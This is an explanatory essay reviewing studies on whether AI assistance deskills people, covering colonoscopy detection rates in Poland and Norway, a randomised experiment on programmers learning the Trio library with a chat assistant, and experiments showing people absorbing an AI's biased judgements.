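The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on or off.

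The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 performed without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the data, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59, down from 62, and doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60, compared with 35.6% of older patients.

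Age can't explain much of the fall, though. To account for all 6 points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by nearly 30 points, and a three-year change in the median age suggests a much smaller shift. The fall also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex. But they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the best detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which they acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by one closer to the average.

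The results with the AI switched on are harder to interpret. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI on and 22.4% with it off, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Perhaps the doctors had become worse and the software made up for about half of the decline. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, in which case there may have been little or no deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They add that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI if doctors in the comparison group are already used to it.

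Even if the doctors did get worse, they may have kept their skill. They knew when the software was off, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Troya and colleagues, whom they cite, found that doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was also being used to detect growths. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark growths may search less thoroughly when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues have no record of whether each doctor searched first or waited for the software, so their study cannot show whether any harm came from accepting the AI's output or just from having the AI available.

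van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, argue that the doctors may have redirected their attention. With software looking for growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. This is possible, but the detection rate with AI gives no sign that patients gained from it.

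The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. These records would be useful for a hospital but not for judging one doctor. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would require about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each period, more than the Polish study had from all 19 doctors combined. Replying to the letter, Budzyń and his co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

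### What happened in Norway when the AI was gone

A larger study from Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across:

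| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors' results in the Norwegian study hardly changed. Allowing for chance, their odds of finding a polyp were between 24% lower and 12% higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. In the Polish study, the odds fell by about 31%. The Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies counted different growths.

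They also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI has gone. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so this isn't a dispute between rival teams.)

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on the AI. It didn't help them find more polyps while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked it too much to use it well. If they didn't rely on it, the result fits the idea that AI harms people's judgment only when they do. But the researchers didn't measure reliance, and doctors who searched carefully and then looked at the AI's boxes would have produced the same figures.

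*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, called the research on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent.

### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Experienced doctors at least have a skill to return to, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning one. Their study was a randomised experiment, so it can show that access to AI caused a difference, unlike the survey in which office workers described their own critical thinking.

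The 52 participants programmed in Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two short tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if asked. All participants were told to work as fast as possible, and afterwards they took a quiz on Trio without AI.

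People who had worked with AI scored 50% on average and people who had worked without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large. (The paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15% and not the 17% it states.)

The AI group saved very little time. They took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These averages may slightly understate the saving, because four people without AI hadn't finished the second task at the 35-minute limit, while everyone with AI had. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

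The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but the result makes sense because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and got more practice fixing them. Reviewing an AI's code also requires debugging skill.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later. The instruction to hurry may also have discouraged people from using the assistant to learn.

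### Delegating, asking and checking

The assistant didn't affect everyone equally. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by what they had asked for and when:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
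| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who delegated the coding or debugging to AI averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12 AI users averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who worked without AI. The seven who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than the four who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher.

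If the way people used the assistant caused these differences, AI did no harm to those who tried to understand the task. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers, or more curious, and would then have done well on the quiz anyway. The fair comparison would then be with the stronger half of those who worked without AI, who must have averaged more than 67%. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost.

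The results suggest that "acceptance" describes the problem too broadly. The two people with the highest scores accepted the assistant's code just as the delegators did, but then asked how it worked. The lowest scores came from people who relied on the assistant to do their checking. The high scorers all worked out, or asked, why the code was right. The delegators didn't make a bad decision by the usual measures of reliance, because the code they accepted was correct. They finished their tasks, but would have struggled to notice an error in the next piece of code.

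A better test would randomly assign some people an assistant that explains but refuses to write code, and others an assistant that writes code without explaining it. Getting people to follow the rules may be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. Hospitals and companies that ask staff to practise without AI could have the same trouble.

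### Trainees who learned with AI

Learning with AI doesn't always go badly. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. They seemed to keep some of that gain after it was turned off, but the remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between individual doctors. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. With so few colonoscopies from those three, the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit. It could also have missed harm, since trainees normally improve over two years and the AI might have slowed that improvement.

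*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies without it than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective, and with so few doctors, one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while those with low detection rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls this a reassuring signal. The doctors could have improved over three years for many other reasons, but they could plausibly have learned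 what to look for from seeing a box around a growth they had overlooked.

That would differ from the programmers' experience. An endoscopist sees the box on the image she is searching, so she can immediately compare it with what she noticed herself. A programmer who pastes in a finished solution has no attempt of her own to compare it with.

### People who learned an AI's bias

If people can learn from an AI's correct answers, they can also pick up its mistakes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on these answers answered "sad" 65% of the time.

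The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When it is hard to predict an answer from the faces, guessing the more common answer improves accuracy. In an extreme test, the researchers trained the system on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". It then answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers with the same slight bias toward "sad", it didn't exaggerate the bias.

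Another 50 people then did the task with the biased system. In each round, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Before using the AI, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. During 300 rounds with it, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations. The figure rose from 50.7% in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last.

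People who did the same task with other people's answers didn't become more biased. When Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as a person's, participants still drifted towards "sad", but chose it only 55.3% of the time. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, the figure was 54.6%. So both the AI's more biased answers and the belief that answers came from an AI contributed to the drift.

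When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 33% of the time. Although they rejected its answer in the other two-thirds of cases, they still came to judge faces more as the AI did. This is evidence that accepting an AI's answers is not the only way working with it can harm people's judgment.

A second experiment separated learning from copying even more clearly. 120 people estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving to the right. They did 30 rounds alone, then 30 with each of three algorithms, in varying order. In the rounds with an algorithm, they decided how much weight to give its estimate before seeing it. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one was right on average but erratic.

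With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. The effect was small (0.28 standard deviations). But in a follow-up, 50 people spent five blocks with only the biased algorithm, and their bias reached about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's bias.

With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, or by 0.32 standard deviations. They did better than with either of the other algorithms, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a follow-up with only the accurate algorithm, errors fell by 3.6 points, though practice may account for some of that.

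In both experiments, people had no other way to find out the right answer, so they learned from the AI's answers much as a pupil learns from a teacher's. Glickman and Sharot point out that this can be rational if the AI seems to be the better judge. A radiologist who later sees biopsy results can notice that the software was wrong. The participants were more like a loan officer who never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid.

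People can take on a bias from AI output even when they receive no advice. Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants more often chose a white man when shown six faces and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. People who saw abstract patterns instead didn't change their choices.

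It isn't clear how long such effects last. In the faces and dots experiments, the researchers measured people's bias while the AI was still giving answers in every round. In the dots experiment, many participants went straight from the biased algorithm to another one, and on average people showed no reliable bias with the other algorithms. A learned bias may therefore fade quickly once people get better information.

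Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were about the same size. An organisation therefore can't rely on its staff to report how AI has changed their judgment. It also can't rely on how often they agree with the AI, because reviewers who have picked up its errors will agree with it more. It could instead test staff on old cases with known outcomes before they start using the system, and on similar cases a year later with the system off. More mistakes in the direction the AI tends to err would point to a learned bias, while a general increase in mistakes would look more like a lost skill.
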